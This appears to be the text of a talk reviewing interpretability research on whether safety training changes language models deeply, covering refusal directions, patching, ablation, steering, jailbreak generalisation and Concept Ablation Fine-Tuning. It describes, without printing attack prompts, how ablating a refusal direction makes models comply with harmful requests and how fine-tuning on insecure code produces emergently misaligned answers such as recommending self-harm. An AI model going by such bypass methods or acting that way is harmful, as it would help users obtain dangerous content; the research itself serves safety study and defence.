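The talk is based on *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026), which studied two reasoning models made by training Llama and Qwen models on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. Adding examples of refusals to the prompt reduced harmful replies on the AdvBench benchmark from 29% to 1% in both models. Harmful replies also fell clearly when the researchers removed the parts of each network that mattered most for reasoning, except those that were also among the most important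 for safe replies. Removing 20% of the network at random made no difference.

The comparison with random removal is valuable but not entirely fair. The team chose how much to remove by checking safety on JailbreakBench, one of the two benchmarks they then used to demonstrate the effect. Their selection rule also protected the parts that were important for safe replies, which random removal did not. Good instruction-following could also explain the prompting result, since a model might refuse when shown examples of refusal even if none of its earlier safety training remained.

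Li and colleagues' safety method, SafeReAct, trains the full model to match the pruned model's activations on harmful prompts. Across four reasoning models, harmful replies on JailbreakBench fell from between 23% and 45% to 1% or less, and accuracy on school maths problems fell by no more than two points. The activations also became more similar to the pruned model's as harmful replies declined. SafeReAct optimises this similarity, so the increase adds little evidence that the method generalises. The behavioural results are much stronger evidence, especially since the training prompts came from a different benchmark.

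### Why an intact representation can be more informative

Activations can provide stronger evidence against a claim of deep change than for one. Suppose a team claims that safety training removed a model's knowledge of how to make a weapon. Finding the activations that carried this knowledge intact would be strong evidence against the claim. Finding them altered would be much weaker evidence for it, because almost any fine-tuning alters activations. Chopra, for example, found large changes in feature values after training on logical inference as well as after safety training.

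Bayes' rule shows how large the difference can be. The odds that the change was deep are multiplied by

$$\frac{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{deep change})}{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{shallow change})}$$

Suppose a measurement shows an altered representation after 95% of deep changes and 70% of shallow ones. Someone who initially thinks a deep change is 50% likely should raise that to only 58% if the representation looks altered, but lower it to 14% if it looks intact. These figures are invented, but if a measurement rarely misses deep changes and often picks up shallow ones, an intact representation is stronger evidence against a deep change than an altered one is for it.

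Many measurements don't meet the first condition. Jiang and colleagues' frozen probe gave almost the same scores to models that differed greatly under perturbation, and the self-other distance in Gemma's MLP layers stayed the same while the model's behaviour changed completely. Cosine similarity also barely registered Chopra's safety training, although the feature values changed a lot. If a measurement misses deep changes nearly as often as shallow ones, an unchanged reading is little evidence that a change was shallow. Recovering the old behaviour is stronger evidence, because if a tenth of the forgotten material restores a model's performance on all of it, the model must have kept something that the unlearning method was supposed to remove.

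One objection is that an intact representation of harm may not be a problem. A model needs to recognise a request for a weapon in order to refuse it, and it may need to know something about weapons to recognise less obvious requests. Jiang and colleagues cite research suggesting that models represent harmfulness and refusal partly separately. Safety training could therefore improve refusals, even on unfamiliar prompts, without changing how the model represents harm. If a team claims only that its method improves refusals, an intact representation is not evidence against that claim.

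Prompting alone may also fail to recover knowledge that fine-tuning can restore. Xu and colleagues tried jailbreaks, other prompt attacks and worked examples on models whose performance had collapsed. None restored the forgotten material, but fine-tuning did. These models were so badly damaged that they might not have responded properly to any prompt, so a model that still works normally would be a better test.

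How much this matters depends on who has access to the model. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune the model, so recoverable knowledge is a direct risk. If users can only send prompts, an intact representation is dangerous only if some prompt can make the model act on it. In the Llama experiments, the token-search attack took a median of 166 steps to reach its target in the base model, counting only successful runs, and 21 in the dissociated model.

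## Causal tests, and whether a mechanism holds on unfamiliar inputs

Safety training can change activations that have little influence on a model's replies. The usual evidence for the third step of the inference, that the changed activations influence replies, is a causal test in which researchers edit an activation and the output changes. This does not establish the fourth step, that the mechanism holds on unfamiliar inputs, because researchers can run the test only on prompts they already have.

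### Patching, ablation and steering

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain patching with an example. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and researchers store one component's activation from that run. They then run the model on "The Colosseum is in" and replace the same component's activation with the stored one. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component is probably important for recalling where a landmark is.

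A patch can also replace only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. Let $v$ be a vector of length 1, and let $a_A$ and $a_B$ be the activations in the two runs. Patching from run A into run B gives

$$a_B' = a_B + (v \cdot a_A - v \cdot a_B)\,v$$

Ablation removes the direction altogether, which amounts to patching in a value of zero:

$$a' = a - (v \cdot a)\,v$$

Steering adds a chosen multiple of the direction, $a' = a + \alpha v$. Suppose $a = (5, 5)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, so $v \cdot a = 7$.

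| Test | Calculation | Edited activation | New value along $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching in a value of 2 | $(5,5) + (2-7)(0.6, 0.8)$ | (2, 1) | 2 |
| Ablation | $(5,5) - 7(0.6, 0.8)$ | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| Steering with $\alpha = 5$ | $(5,5) + 5(0.6, 0.8)$ | (8, 9) | 12 |

The part of the activation at right angles to $v$ is the same in all three rows.

Ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on the direction, while steering tests whether a push along it is enough to change the behaviour. A large enough push may change the behaviour even if the model doesn't normally use the direction. Ablation can miss a direction that the model does use, because other components may compensate for the one removed. Setting activations to zero can also put them outside their normal range. If they normally lie between 6 and 8 along $v$, zeroing them disturbs the model about as much as doubling them,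 so some researchers substitute the average instead.

In the best-known positive result, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a direction in each of 13 open chat models whose removal made the model comply with harmful requests. Adding the direction made the model refuse harmless ones. Because removing and adding it had opposite effects, this is good evidence for the third step in those models.

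### Directions that detect a behaviour without controlling it

Ablation and steering can give different results. In 2026 an independent researcher tested directions for refusal and sycophancy in several open models, finding each direction both by difference in means and by logistic regression. Steering changed the behaviour in every case, but ablation often failed. In Gemma 2, removing the difference-in-means direction made refusals 3 percentage points more common, whereas removing the logistic-regression direction reduced them. In Llama 3, removing the difference-in-means direction reduced sycophancy, but removing the logistic-regression direction had no effect.

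The Gemma result is probably due to the weakness of difference in means that the three-coordinate example illustrated. If the fitted direction mostly tracks length or formality, removing it leaves most of the model's real signal intact. The researcher therefore removed the largest source of variation within the classes and fitted the direction again. Ablating the new direction lowered Gemma's refusals by 17 points, which supports this explanation, although the check covered only two behaviours.

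Arithmetic allows a stricter test, because researchers know what a correct edit should do. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studies how Olmo 3 7B adds large numbers. Probes decoded the carries from its activations about equally well after supervised fine-tuning and after full post-training. Dalton then paired problems so that switching one incoming carry should change a single digit of the answer, and used an alignment search to find which part of an activation to swap between the two problems.

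The swap produced the complete predicted answer on one of 64 held-out pairs (1.6%) in the fine-tuned model and on eight (12.5%) in the fully trained one. Replacing whole activations over eight tokens never produced it. Dalton suggests the model may spread the computation over many places or represent carries non-linearly, or the search may have covered the wrong places. The failures therefore don't rule out that the model uses carries, but it would have been wrong to infer from the probes that the carries could be edited at those places.

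### Successful patches through an unused pathway

A causal test can also succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network small enough to check by hand. It turns an input $x$ into three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and computes its output as

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The first hidden value has no effect on the output, the second is always zero, and the third carries the signal. Now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which leaves out the third value entirely. The hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to

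$$(1, 0, 1) + \frac{5-1}{\sqrt{2}}\,v = (3, 2, 1)$$

and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This is the same result as patching the third value, so the test seems to have found where the network stores its input. In fact the patch worked by raising the second value to 2, which no input ever does.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Each test sentence introduces two people, such as Mary and John, then describes John giving something away and stops just before the recipient's name. The right answer is therefore "Mary". The researchers searched for directions that encode the order of the two names, and measured how much a patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

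| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that can't affect the output | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction found in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, passes the check because it works nearly as well without its inactive part. The direction in the MLP layer loses most of its effect without that part, and patching the whole layer doesn't change the answer at all.

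In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They applied the same check to the third hidden value of the small network, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the genuine carrier of the signal, and it failed too. Patching 5 into 1 gives an output of 5 with the full direction, but only 1.8 without the inactive part. They also regard 4.2% of answers flipped as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection and argued that several components may produce the answer together, so one can matter without flipping the answer alone.

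Wu and colleagues are right that the check can't define which mechanisms are real, but the example is still a warning about generalisation. No input to the small network produces the hidden values $(3, 2, 1)$, so an experiment that creates them shows how the network responds to an artificial state and gives no evidence about unfamiliar inputs. Researchers can guard against creating such states by checking whether their edited activations fall within the range that real prompts produce.

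### Safety directions that also carry general ability

Even a direction that the model uses may not be specific to safety. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether safety training occupies its own subspace, a set of directions that later training could avoid. They worked mainly with weights. For five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they subtracted the weights before safety or alignment training from the weights afterwards and extracted the largest directions of change.

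They then fine-tuned the models on either maths problems or harmful examples, and kept only the part of the new change that lay in those directions. These directions made both kinds of training more effective than random directions did, whereas directions specific to safety should have mattered more for harmful training than for maths. The advantage could be small. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, harmful training raised Llama 3.2 1B from 2.80 to 4.07. Keeping only the largest three quarters of the directions gave 3.66, while two random selections of the same size gave 3.55 and 3.56.

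A second experiment mixed 20% harmful examples into the maths data and removed the supposed safety directions from the resulting change. Harmfulness fell at about the same rate as when random directions were removed, but maths accuracy fell more sharply. The method had therefore mostly undone part of the training, though a developer who saw only the fall in harmfulness might think that it had isolated safety.

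Ponkshe and colleagues also report that harmful and harmless prompts occupy overlapping subspaces of the activations. Probes can still separate the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly, because two clusters can vary along the same directions and lie on opposite sides of a boundary. The result is evidence against defences that filter out a whole subspace, but much weaker evidence against the existence of a refusal direction.

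### What a causal test supports

Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability findings often fail to generalise because the evidence answers a different question from the one in the claim. They sort the questions with a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

- **Association:** do these activations predict refusal?
- **Intervention:** does changing them change how often the model refuses, on average, over the prompts tested?
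- **Counterfactual:** would this jailbreak, which succeeded, have failed if the activations had been different?

Evidence at one level doesn't justify a claim at a higher one. Patching, ablation and steering show what happens when researchers intervene on a model. If steering along a vector produces refusals, researchers have found a way to control refusal, but they haven't shown that the model itself uses the vector to decide whether to refuse, or that no other pathway would also produce refusals.

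Joshi and colleagues add that several explanations can fit the same experimental results. They give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, two explanations of how a model refuses can predict the same behaviour on every prompt in a test set but different behaviour under a new attack.

To see how common the mismatch is, they examined 186 claims in 50 papers. In roughly half, the wording could be read as stronger than the evidence. They judged this by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely, so the figure is a better measure of how papers are worded than of how many findings are false.

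Neel Nanda and other interpretability researchers defend a more pragmatic standard, which is to choose a realistic task and judge a method by whether it helps with that task. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task is informative about another only if it rules out explanations under which the method would succeed at the first and fail at the second. That seems right, but their own framework faces a similar difficulty. Researchers can use it to state which assumptions would make a finding generalise, but they still have to check that those assumptions hold for the new inputs. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested whether the framework predicts failures in advance.

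#### When an effect carries over

The branch of causal inference that studies this problem calls it transportability. In the simplest case, the effect of an edit depends on a known property $z$ of the prompt, and two settings differ only in how common each value of $z$ is. The average effect in the new setting is then

$$\text{effect}_{\text{new}} = \sum_z \text{effect}(z)\, P_{\text{new}}(z)$$

Suppose that removing a direction lowers refusals by 60 points on plain requests and by 10 points on role-play. If 90% of the test prompts are plain requests and the rest are role-play, the average effect is 55 points. If only 30% are plain, the average is 25 points, although nothing inside the model has changed. Researchers can calculate this average for any mix of prompt types on which they have measured the effect, but not for a mix that includes a new, untested attack family.

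In *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a change can matter. They fitted refusal directions to data in which 95% of the harmful prompts used an adversarial style, such as role-play, and 95% of the harmless ones were direct requests. They then tested the directions on new prompts with the same mix and with the mix reversed. For each prompt, they edited the activation to push the model towards refusing a harmless request or complying with a harmful one. The edit ratio compares the likelihood of the original kind of reply with that of the opposite kind, so a value below 1 means the edit worked. The table gives the results for difference-in-means directions.

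| Model and layer | Probe accuracy, same mix | Probe accuracy, reversed | Edit ratio, same mix | Edit ratio, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, layer 10 | 94.7% | 44.0% | 0.007 | 0.044 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, layer 10 | 95.3% | 24.0% | 0.78 | 3.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, layer 15 | 94.0% | 22.7% | 0.43 | 2.20 |

In Qwen, a direction that passed the causal test on familiar prompts failed it on the reversed mix. In Gemma, editing a direction still worked on the reversed mix, even though that direction had become worse than guessing as a probe. Neither a probe's accuracy nor an edit's success on the original mix reliably predicted whether the edit would work on the reversed mix.

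Reversing the mix is a harsh test, and the direction may not cause all of the rise in Qwen. With the mix reversed, most of the harmful prompts are blunt requests. The model probably refuses these most firmly, and those refusals would be hard to change with any edit.

Karlekar and colleagues propose a method that learns one direction shared by all styles plus a correction for each style. With the correction, the reversed edit ratio at Qwen's layer 15 fell to 0.76, so the edit worked again, but at layer 10 it was still 2.45. The correction requires knowing the prompt's style, so it isn't available for styles absent from training. The shared direction alone gave 2.76 and 9.10, worse than the simple difference in means. In Gemma it worked very well, with a ratio of 0.010.

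### Extrapolating from mechanisms

Philosophers of science have discussed this problem in medicine, where a doctor may want to know whether a drug that worked in a trial will work in patients unlike those in the trial. The doctor could find out how the drug works and check that the mechanism operates in the same way in the new patients. But that check requires the doctor to know a good deal about the new patients already, perhaps enough to make the extrapolation unnecessary. Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

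Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013) add three further difficulties in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*. Knowledge of a mechanism is usually incomplete, the mechanism may not operate the same way outside the laboratory, and it can behave paradoxically. For instance, some drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack increased deaths. Howick and colleagues conclude that knowledge of mechanisms can reduce the problem of extrapolation but not solve it.

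Steel responds to the circle by arguing that researchers need to compare only the stages most likely to differ, not the whole mechanism. A difference early in the process should show up at any later stage that everything passes through. One of Steel's examples is aflatoxin, a mould toxin that readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. Researchers could argue that rats are the better guide to humans by comparing how the liver processes the toxin in each species, without experimenting on people.

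For refusal, the corresponding stages might be recognising that a request is harmful, activating a refusal direction, and writing the refusal. The last stage is probably similar for most prompts. Recognition is most likely to differ, because a new jailbreak works by making a harmful request look like something else.

There is some evidence that models can rely on narrow cues to recognise jailbreaks. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse several families of jailbreak and looked for the directions along which its activations had changed. The largest direction predicted refusal well in the later layers, while smaller directions in the middle layers responded to more specific cues. One responded to words such as "Imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical", and Pan and colleagues linked another to recognising a single type of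 attack. A causal test of the largest direction could therefore succeed on every known attack even if the model still depended on cues that a new attack lacks.

To make a comparison in Steel's sense, researchers would measure whether some prompts from a new attack family activate the refusal direction as strongly as familiar attacks do, then test whether removing the direction has the same effect on both. But a network may have no single stage that all information must pass through. Each layer adds to the residual stream without erasing what is there, so later layers can use information that bypasses the refusal direction, and new and familiar attacks that match at one layer may still differ elsewhere.

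The comparison also requires examples of the new attack, so it is most useful when counting refusals on those examples is uninformative, for example because failures are rare or harmful replies are hard to recognise. The comparison can't be made for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, so the extrapolator's circle remains in that case.

Safety methods may generalise differently even if they share a mechanism. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* examines three methods, each of which matches a different kind of internal state, and traces all three to one linear pathway in the residual stream. In one experiment, Gemma 3 27B was trained to resist prompts that lead it to adopt one harmful persona, then tested on 44 personas. Matching the MLP states eliminated persona adoption, matching attention patterns gave only partial protection, and matching residual-stream activations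 gave inconsistent results.

### Removing concepts during training

The strongest causal evidence for generalisation comes from Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT), a method that edits activations during training. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. Their main test case was emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also starts giving harmful answers, such as recommending self-harm, to unrelated questions.

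The researchers first looked for interpretable directions in the activations with either principal components or a sparse autoencoder, using only the training data and the fine-tuned model's replies to generic chat prompts. They then read the text that activated each direction and chose the directions for undesired concepts. Some of these responded to text about crime, violence or secrets. Finally, they fine-tuned the model on the unchanged insecure code while removing the chosen directions from its activations.

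If the columns of $V$ are the chosen directions, at right angles to each other and of length 1, the edit and its effect on the training signal are

$$a' = (I - VV^T)\,a, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a} = (I - VV^T)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a'}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. The first equation is the ablation formula for several directions at once. The second follows from the chain rule, and means that the gradient passing back through the edit has no component along the removed directions. The edited layer therefore gives earlier layers no incentive to write to those directions, and the layers after it can't learn to use them there. The edit is in place only during training.

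CAFT reduced misaligned answers about tenfold, and the models still learned to write insecure code. With principal components, the reduction was 18-fold for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold for Mistral Small 24B. Casademunt and colleagues also tested two other explanations. CAFT might simply make the model learn less, so they trained ordinary models on fewer examples of insecure code. At the same level of insecure coding, the CAFT models were much less misaligned. Removing any directions might also help, but removing random directions or the largest principal components reduced misalignment less than removing the directions researchers had chosen for their meaning.

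That last control may explain why CAFT succeeded where Ponkshe and colleagues' projections failed. They selected directions by size, and large directions probably matter for most of what a model learns. The studies also differ in that CAFT edited activations during training, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues edited weight changes afterwards.

Casademunt and colleagues also used tasks in which a misleading pattern held in every training example. In one, the model had to choose the pronoun that fitted a sentence's grammar, but the right pronoun also always matched a profession's gender stereotype. The training data therefore fitted both rules. Ordinary fine-tuning generalised incorrectly to test sentences where the stereotype pointed to the wrong answer. On some of these tasks, CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100%.

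These results bear directly on the fourth step. The researchers chose directions without using the test questions, and the choice changed behaviour on those questions as intended. But they knew what kind of failure to look for, because emergent misalignment had already been documented and the pronoun task had a known shortcut. A developer worried about an unknown failure would have to guess which concepts to remove.

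CAFT also depends on finding directions that isolate the unwanted concept. It failed on one task that combined a question about subject–verb agreement with one about pronouns, two concepts that the researchers found hard to separate. Picking directions takes a lot of manual work. The model may also learn the same concept in another way, or learn a different bad generalisation. Casademunt and colleagues expect that training on examples of good behaviour, where they are available, would probably work better for emergent misalignment. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) tries to avoid the manual work by finding the direction from the change in the model's weights.

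Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inoculation Adapters* that any method that limits generalisation will look good in tests of this kind if the wanted behaviour is narrow, such as writing insecure code, and the unwanted behaviour is its spread to other topics. The comparison with random directions makes this a less likely explanation of CAFT's results but doesn't exclude it. To avoid this problem, Riché and colleagues used nine setups in which a wanted and an unwanted trait could both generalise, such as answering in French and giving misaligned advice. On average, CAFT offered a worse trade-off between the two than their own method, although the confidence intervals were wide and they derived CAFT's directions from different data than the original study used.

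## Predicting behaviour on unseen inputs from internal evidence

Causal tests show what happens when researchers edit activations on prompts they already have. A more direct test of the fourth step is to examine a model's internals on familiar inputs, predict how it will behave on unfamiliar ones, and check the prediction. Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning came close, but it targeted a failure that was already known. Two studies from 2025 made such predictions and got many right, but they reached different conclusions about whether the internal evidence has to be causal.

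### Two rules that fit the same training data

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to label strings of brackets true or false. Two different rules fitted the training strings equally well. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ symbols of a string of length $n$. Under the equal-count rule, a string is true if

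$$o(n) = c(n)$$

Under the nested rule, every closing bracket must also have an earlier opening bracket to match:

$$o(n) = c(n) \quad \text{and} \quad o(j) \ge c(j) \ \text{ for every } j$$

| Example string | Equal-count rule | Nested rule | Where such strings appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | True | True | Training and familiar tests |
| `()))` | False | False | Training and familiar tests |
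| `())(` | True | False | Unfamiliar tests only |

All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, so an ordinary test could not show which rule a model had learned. On 1,000 unfamiliar strings like the one in the last row, 66 models labelled every string true, as the equal-count rule requires. Another 28 labelled at least 90% of the strings false, which is close to what the nested rule requires.

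Another 18 models classified the unfamiliar strings by their first symbol alone. They can't have done this on familiar strings, because it would have mislabelled half of the false ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the models learned this rule early in training and later learned to suppress it, but only on familiar strings. If so, a part of a model that has no visible effect on familiar inputs can control the model's behaviour on unfamiliar ones.

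#### The attention pattern

To predict which rule a model would use, Li and colleagues looked at its attention heads, the parts of a layer that gather information from earlier tokens. Each head gives every token a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. These models produce their answer at a marker after the last bracket, so the researchers recorded the weights each head assigned from that position.

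Li and colleagues called position $j$ a violation if $o(j) < c(j)$. In `()))`, the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones goes 1, 0, −1, −2, so the third and fourth positions are violations. If a head gives the four brackets weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, with the rest going to the start and end markers, a threshold of 0.2 separates the violations from the other positions. A head can also separate them by giving the violations less weight than the other positions. They called a head hierarchical if it separated the two kinds of position on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both.

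The nested rule depends on tracking violations, which a model that only counts brackets does not need to do. The researchers therefore expected models with a hierarchical head to follow the nested rule on unfamiliar strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head labelled most of the unfamiliar strings false, as the nested rule requires. However, only 68% of the models that labelled most of these strings false had a hierarchical head, so looking for the head would miss about a third of them. One-layer models never had a hierarchical head and never learned the nested rule.

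Li and colleagues also tested predictions on models they had not used to fit the predictors. The table gives the AUC for telling nested-rule models from the rest.

| Predictor | Random held-out models | Models with an unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Fifteen summary statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

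The training settings were the number of layers, the number of heads per layer and the weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. For randomly chosen models, these settings predicted the rule better than internal evidence did. Internal evidence did better only for combinations of settings that the predictor had not seen. This comparison puts the settings at a slight disadvantage, because all the models in such a group have the same depth and weight decay, so the number of heads is the only setting that can distinguish them. But internal evidence would be most useful in this case, because two models can have nearly the same training settings and still generalise differently. The attention patterns gave some indication of how each model would generalise.

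#### Turning statements into questions

Li and colleagues repeated the test on 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. The models had about 19 million parameters each and differed essentially only in their random seeds. Given "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", a model should write "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" It could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. These are the same word in every training sentence, but not in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first-auxiliary rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

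This time the researchers looked for attention heads in the first three layers that put more than 0.2 of their attention on the main clause's auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Fifty-nine of the 79 models had one. Based on the reported precision and recall, about 45 of those 59 models (76%) mostly used the main-clause rule on unfamiliar sentences, compared with about 8 of the 20 without one (40%). The AUC was 0.76 in held-out tests.

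The replication worked, although the prediction and the reasoning behind it were weaker than for brackets. In a familiar sentence the main auxiliary is also the first one, so a head that attends to the first auxiliary would show exactly the same pattern. A researcher with only one model could not have told from this measurement which rule to expect. The evidence that the pattern is associated with the main-clause rule comes from comparing 79 models.

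### Heads that work against the rule they predict

Li and colleagues tested whether hierarchical heads carry out the nested rule, which is the obvious explanation for the bracket results. They replaced every head's attention weights with equal weights on all earlier tokens, which removes any attention pattern, and measured the models again.

The effect of the ablation depended on the type of head. Heads that the study calls violation-detecting always give violations more weight, and models with these heads followed the nested rule less after the ablation, as expected. Sign-matching heads give violations more weight only if the string ends on one, and otherwise favour the other positions. Models with these heads followed the nested rule more after the ablation. So sign-matching heads were suppressing the nested rule, even though their presence predicted that a model would follow it. Ablating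 one head at a time gave the same pattern with smaller effects.

This reversal needs qualifying, because for the ablation result the researchers classified heads by what they did on unfamiliar strings. When they classified heads by familiar strings instead, as anyone making a prediction would have to, ablation tended to weaken the nested rule for both types. The two classifications differ because 25% of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to consistently favouring violations on unfamiliar ones. A description of a head that is accurate on every familiar input can therefore be wrong on new ones.

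The ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it substantially changed behaviour on unfamiliar strings. Across models, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.24. A team that ran this causal test only on familiar strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered. Li and colleagues suggest that models have backup circuits that compensate for the missing attention on familiar strings but are unreliable on unfamiliar ones.

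In the question-formation models, ablating the predictive heads changed behaviour on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average. The heads predicted the rule but had no detectable effect in this test on whether the models followed it.

### Predicting which answers will be correct

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict which of a model's answers would be correct when the prompts changed. They mostly used Llama 3 8B Instruct. They introduced two methods, which are easiest to follow on a task where the model names the country that a city is in.

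Both methods start by finding where the model represents the country. The researchers take pairs of familiar prompts that the model answers correctly, such as one about Lyon and one about Nairobi. They search for a small set of directions in the activations such that copying the values along them from the Lyon run to the Nairobi run changes the answer from Kenya to France. This is patching along several directions at once. With the directions as the columns of $Q$, the edit is

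$$a' = (I - QQ^T)\,a_{\text{Nairobi}} + QQ^T a_{\text{Lyon}}$$

In this model, the best place to make the swap was the last token of the city's name, at layers 13 and 14.

**Counterfactual simulation** tests whether the model reached a new answer through the same directions. Suppose the prompt is now in an unfamiliar format, and the model says that Osaka is in Japan. The researchers copy the country directions from this run into runs on, say, 20 familiar prompts about other cities. If the model answers "Japan" in 18 of them, the score is 0.9, and they predict that the original answer was correct. If it does so in only 4, the country directions probably did not produce the answer, so they predict an error. With $k$ familiar prompts, the score is

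$$f = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{answer in edited run } i = \text{answer to the new prompt}\big]$$

The calculation doesn't require the correct answer. But a model that represents the wrong country and then reports it faithfully would also get a high score.

**Value probing** avoids the extra runs. The researchers train a linear classifier on familiar prompts to read the country from the same directions. For a new prompt, they take the probability of the most likely country as the score:

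$$f = \max_i \; p(\text{country } i \mid Q^T a)$$

A probability of 0.95 means the activation looks like a clear case of one country. At 0.3, the activation lies between several countries, so the researchers predict an error.

#### Results on five tasks

Besides naming countries, the tasks were picking out the name that appears only once in a sentence, judging whether a price lies in a given range, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and withholding knowledge of Harry Potter when instructed to in the system prompt. The Harry Potter task is the most like a safety task, because to answer correctly the model must withhold information it has learned.

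Huang and colleagues changed the prompts for each task in two ways that made the model less accurate without changing the task. The table shows the AUC for telling correct answers from wrong ones, before and after one of those changes. The confidence score uses the probabilities the model gives to its output tokens, and each of its figures is the best of four versions. The probe predicts correctness from the activation at the last token of the prompt.

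| Task and change | Confidence | Last-token probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepeated name, Chinese names | 0.935 → 0.767 | 0.822 → 0.607 | 0.804 → 0.611 | 0.999 → 0.997 |
| Price range, new currency sign | 0.804 → 0.631 | 0.955 → 0.627 | 0.888 → 0.777 | 0.907 → 0.856 |
| Country of a city, unusual worked examples | 0.836 → 0.739 | 0.895 → 0.858 | 0.603 → 0.652 | 0.908 → 0.931 |
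| Exam questions, distracting extra option | 0.810 → 0.770 | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.798 → 0.774 | 0.785 → 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, reworded prompt | 0.682 → 0.739 | 0.940 → 0.648 | 0.774 → 0.649 | 0.919 → 0.772 |

Testing on familiar prompts can be a poor way to choose a method. On the price task, the ordinary probe beat counterfactual simulation on familiar prompts, with an AUC of 0.955 against 0.907. After the researchers replaced the dollar sign with another currency symbol, the probe's AUC fell to 0.627, while counterfactual simulation still scored 0.856. The ranking also reversed on the exam and Harry Potter tasks. Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes and raised the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier baselines. Value probing was often weaker than simpler methods.

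Part of the gain came from locating the causal directions. On the price, name and country tasks, a correctness probe trained on these directions generally did better on changed prompts than one trained on the last token. On the other two tasks, the causal directions are at the last token, so both probes gave nearly the same results. Counterfactual simulation still beat both probes on the Harry Potter prompts in the table, so copying the activation and observing the answer helped predict behaviour more than reading the activation alone.

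#### The need for a known mechanism

Both methods require an account of how the model solves the task, which Huang and colleagues took from earlier interpretability research. For the exam questions, the account covers only how the model selects one of the lettered options, not how it works out the law or algebra. The researchers argue that a partial account can therefore be enough, and the result on the distracting option supports this. On familiar exam questions, though, the model's own confidence was the better predictor.

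The experiments also used changes that leave the correct way of solving the task as it was. For example, a new currency sign doesn't change what it means for a price to lie in a range. Some jailbreaks may be similar, such as a harmful request with unusual spelling. Others may give the model a different reason to comply, so that the refusal mechanism works as usual but something else overrides it. The experiments provide little evidence about such attacks. Even on the Harry Potter task, where the only change was a reworded prompt, the method's AUC was 0.772, so it ranked the failure above the success in more than a fifth of pairs.

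### Whether a predictor has to be causal

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses to produce its answers can reliably predict what it will do. Li and colleagues conclude that a feature can predict behaviour without contributing to it. Both conclusions may hold, because the first study compares many inputs to the same model and the second compares many models on the same kind of input.

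Within one model, a feature that merely correlates with the right answer on familiar inputs may stop doing so when the inputs change. The last-token probe for prices probably relied on such a feature. A feature the model uses to compute its answer is harder to separate from that answer, so it makes sense that causal features stayed predictive for longer.

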